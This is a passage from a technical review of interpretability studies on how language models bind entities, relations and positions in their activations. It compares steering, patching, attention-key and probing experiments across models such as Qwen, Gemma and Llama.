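Changing the relation tests the CBR account more cleanly than changing the person. The rates combine two test orders, and in one of them Bob appears before Alice. That swaps their entity indices, so a vector for changing the person should partly fail under either account. Eating comes before carrying in both orders, so a vector that moved the relation index, or one that changed the meaning from "eats" to "carries", should still work. In Qwen, the vector for the original pair of questions reached only 22.6%, compared with 61.6% for the vector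 matched to the new places. Gemma shows the same pattern at lower rates. Llama's results don't distinguish the accounts, because even the real state for the new question rarely changed its answer.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the last token carries a free-standing relation index. But a model still has to match both the person and the relation to work out that a question about what Alice carries refers to the third fact. That fact's place in the list may be the result of that match.

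A second test checks whether the changes add up. If the state is the sum of an entity part and a relation part, the separate effects of changing the person and changing the relation should sum to the effect of changing both. If the state carries the fact's place instead, they need not. Suppose the four places lie at 0, 1, 2 and 4 along a line. Moving from fact 1 to fact 3 adds 2, and moving from fact 1 to fact 2 adds 1. These changes sum to 3, but moving from fact 1 to fact 4 adds 4.

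Adding the vector for the joint change gave the predicted answer in 68.5% of cases in Qwen, 57.1% in Gemma and 26.0% in Llama. Adding the two separate vectors gave it in 43.8%, 44.0% and 18.8%, respectively. The difference between the joint vector and the sum of the separate vectors was about half as long as the joint vector.

Zhou then predicted the direction of the mismatch from the average states for each place in the list. The cosines between the predicted and measured directions were 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46, compared with −0.02 after scrambling the places. Place explains some of the mismatch, but even the highest cosine accounts for only about 22% of the mismatch's squared length. Much of what happens when person and relation change together remains unexplained by either account.

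Some of Zhou's results look more like the CBR grid. In lists of facts such as "Alice loves Bob", a question can ask about either side of the same fact, either whom Alice loves or who loves Bob. Averages for each combination of fact and side explained 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation between questions in new lists, and adding a fact part to a side part explained nearly as much (77%, 58% and 63%). The state after the question can therefore hold two coordinates at once, one for the fact and one for the side. The side coordinate is relational, but it represents a role within a relation, not the type of relation.

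### Tokens and layers

The two groups' results conflict less directly than they appear to, because the groups mostly measured different things. Dai and colleagues fitted their main projection to the attributes in the story, where the interrupted lists are good evidence against a code for place in the whole story. Zhou read only the end of the prompt, so the attributes could encode both indices while the question encodes a single place. The attributes could also encode place alongside the indices, since a regression fitted to the indices would not necessarily reveal it.

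The studies share one model, Qwen3-8B, but intervened at different depths. Zhou's vector changed at least 10% of answers only from about layer 22 to 28 of 36, while Dai and colleagues steered layers 10 to 20. A model might use an entity index and a relation index in its middle layers to find the right fact, then pass on only that fact's place in the list. Nobody has tested this sequence. A researcher could shift the relation index in layers 10 to 20 on one of Zhou's rearranged lists, then check whether the state at layer 22 had changed to represent the predicted fact's place.

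The questions differ too. Zhou asked directly what someone eats, a format that Dai and colleagues avoided because it lets a model match words.

### Position, name and pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated retrieval by place from other retrieval methods. Their test copies the last-token state from one text into another, with the words arranged so that each method gives a different answer. The original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks what Ann loves.

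| What the copied state carries | What it picks out in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the pair (positional) | the second pair | jam |
| The name in the question (lexical) | Ann's pair | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (reflexive) | the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the lookup | Tim's pair | tea |

The reflexive case could be trivial, because the copied state might already contain the answer "pie". To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original text. Copying the state then no longer produced the second text's answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state must therefore have held a pointer that works only if the word is in the text.

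Which method matters most depends on the answer's position in its group. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activation at "tea" can contain the earlier name "Tim", but not the reverse. The lexical method therefore dominated the reflexive one when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one dominated when the answer came first. In the CBR stories, the city usually follows the person's name, so the model could identify Berlin partly as the city whose activation contains "Jose".

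Position alone poorly predicted the answers of the smaller Gemma model, Gemma-2-2b-it, on lists of 20. Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored the agreement between predicted and actual answer probabilities from 0 to 1. A rule that always chose the item at the copied position averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. The formula that combines all three methods reached 95% agreement, partly because its position signal spreads to neighbouring items. Agreement fell to about 85% when the signal was limited to one position.

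These findings also change what another of Zhou's experiments can establish. Zhou replaced the whole last-token state with one from a prompt containing a different list. When the replacement state came from a question about the third fact in its own list, the models usually answered with the third fact in the list they were now given (80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama). But the two lists shared no names or foods. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the lexical and reflexive methods needed, the model relied on position instead. Zhou's test therefore shows how well position works when the other methods cannot be used. It doesn't measure how much position contributes to answering an ordinary question.

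Unlike replacing the state, adding the ordinal vector leaves any trace of the original name in place, and that trace can interfere with the vector. On the same lists, adding the vector succeeded in 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% of cases, well below the rates for replacement. Such a trace would help explain the gap, but the vector may also miss parts of the position code that vary between lists.

### Order and words inside attention

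If a model looks up a fact by its place or by a word, some attention heads should compare that information at the question with the same information in the text. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for this comparison directly in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. In each head, the attending token produces a query vector, q, and each earlier token produces a key vector, k. The head attends most where the product q·k is largest.

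Lee and colleagues took pairs of queries and keys that match in one feature, and others that don't, and computed

ΔC = mean of q kᵀ (matching) − mean of q kᵀ (not matching)

Suppose each vector contains two numbers, one for order and one for the word, and each number is 1 or −1. If the orders match and the words are unrelated, the mean of q kᵀ is 1 in the order–order cell and 0 elsewhere. If the orders are opposite, that cell is −1. The difference between the two means, ΔC, has a single non-zero entry, which links order in the query to order in the key. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the feature's directions in the query and the key.

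They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct, using texts that put nine objects in nine boxes. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and object identity nine or ten. They then swapped coordinates between the correct box's attention key and another box's. Swapping either the order or the identity coordinates moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same sizes had almost no effect.

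The box with the matching order also held the object named in the question, so information about that word could leak into the order subspace. Lee and colleagues limited this leakage by asking about one fixed object when they fitted the subspace and about different objects when they tested it. A direction for the fixed object would not help much with the others.

This result agrees with the mixture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, and it supports the part of the CBR account that says a question token and a story token can be matched through a small subspace for order. The method also addresses a weakness of the CBR steering, because it finds the directions on both sides of the lookup instead of assuming that they are the same. But every text has only one relation, and the experiment measures where the head attends, not what the model answers.

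Researchers could use the same method to search for a relation index. The matching key would come from the city that has the relation in the question, and the other key from a different city linked to the same person. They would also need stories with the facts and introductions reordered, so that position and meaning don't produce the same contrast.

### Combining two families

The last few experiments mostly alter the question. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) instead altered the stored text by combining states from two contexts with different names. In one context, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. In the other, Daisy, Eve and Fiona are related in the same way. The researchers replaced the states in all layers at the first mention of Beth with those from the first mention of Eve, then asked the model about the resulting family.

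| What the copied state carries besides Eve's name | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that Daisy is her mother | Daisy | not predicted |
| A place in the sequence of words | Alice | none, because the text still gives Carol to Beth |
| A role shared by both mentions of the same person | Alice | Carol |

Gemma-3-27B treated Alice as Eve's mother, Carol as Eve's daughter, and Carol as Alice's granddaughter. A code for word position can't explain the last two results, because the second statement still named Beth. Rearranging the position signals in the stored states hardly changed the answers either. Other models that could do the underlying task gave similar results across 14 kinds of relationship, including age comparisons and biological interactions.

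The result fits an entity index well. Beth is the second person to appear, so both mentions of her could carry the number 2. Eve's state would carry the same number, which would connect her to the second statement. But in these texts the second person to appear also belongs to the middle generation, so the shared tag could be either an arbitrary index or a role in the family tree. Stating the second relationship first would distinguish these two explanations.

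Qin and colleagues also tested whether name and role combine by addition in the models' states. They took the states for the same name in two different roles, subtracted one from the other to cancel the name, and used the difference to swap the roles of two people in a new context. For most kinds of relationship, the models then answered as if the two people had swapped roles. Feng and Steinhardt had found a similar additive structure for separate pairs, and this result extends it to people who take part in more than one relationship.

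Another experiment by Qin and colleagues held the names and their order fixed and changed only one relation. One text says that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and the other says that Alice has a mother, Beth. Both then say that Beth has a daughter, Carol. The researchers copied the states for the second statement from one text into the other. The models' answers about Alice and Carol then mostly matched the first statement of the text that received the states. If Carol's state recorded her place in the whole family, the answers should have matched the text the states came from. The models seem to store each relationship as a separate link and combine the links when a question requires it, although there were exceptions, mainly in family trees.

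This is compatible with a CBR cell, which also describes one link between an entity and an attribute. Order alone does not easily explain it, since the order is identical in both texts. The comparison with the CBR models is loose, though, because reliable inference in these tasks appeared only in models with more than about ten billion parameters, and Dai and colleagues used models with eight billion.

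The links can even be one-directional. Qin and colleagues edited a few of the keys and values through which Gemma retrieves names, which made the model answer that Beth's mother was Daisy while still answering that Alice's daughter was Beth. Dai and colleagues asked only for attributes of a given entity, such as the city where Jose lives, so their steering results may not apply to the reverse question, such as who lives in Berlin.

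### Present, but used only for some questions

A token's activations can also encode a fact that the model doesn't use to answer an obvious question about that fact. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters, each of which implied one trait, such as patience or bravery. They trained a probe on the activations at the full stops. On separate prompts, the probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well.

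The probe used different directions for a trait of the current character and for the same trait of the previous one. The correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.11. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two sets of directions "slots".

The model used the previous-character slot for questions that relate neighbouring characters, such as who came after Alice or whether two adjacent characters have conflicting traits. For a direct question, such as whether anyone is tall, it used only the current-character slot at the tall character's own description. The next character's activations also contained the answer, but the model didn't retrieve it from there.

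If a deletion test used only direct questions, the previous-character slot would therefore seem to do nothing. Bogdan and Lindsey also describe sentences that force one token to hold two bindings, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Open-weight models scored near chance on questions about these sentences, while some newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, could answer them.

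The CBR probes read each attribute at its own token, which corresponds to the current-character slot and is the more favourable case. If a probe read Eric's home from a token in Ian's sentence, we would need much stronger evidence that the model uses that information. Use also depends on the question, so steering that works for "Jose to" doesn't show that the model uses the same subspace for every task involving Jose's relations.

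### When a stereotype conflicts with the text

A stereotype can also serve as a cue that conflicts with a stored fact. Dai and colleagues compared their projection with propositional probes, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. These probes use a binding subspace, found with a method based on second derivatives, to turn activations into statements about who has which attribute.

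The comparison uses the texts about a nurse and a CEO whose genders follow from where each lives. The table gives accuracy on Tulu-2-13B for texts that agree with the stereotype and texts that contradict it.

| Method | Agrees with the stereotype | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Propositional probes | about 0.93 | about 0.83 |
| CBR projection | 0.95 | 0.94 |

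Dai and colleagues estimated the figures for the other two methods from bar charts in the earlier paper. The gap between 0.94 and 0.83 is too large to be explained by a small error in reading the charts, and with 400 test texts it is unlikely to be chance. The CBR projection lost almost no accuracy when the stereotype was wrong, so it can't have relied on the usual association between jobs and genders. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell to 0.56, so here too the activations contained information that didn't determine the answer.

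But the test doesn't separate the binding from order. In the printed example, the nurse comes before the CEO, and the nurse's gender comes before the CEO's. A projection that recorded only whether a gender word came first or second would give the right entity index every time, with or without a stereotype. Stating the CEO's gender first in half of the texts would show whether the projection follows the person or the order of the sentences.
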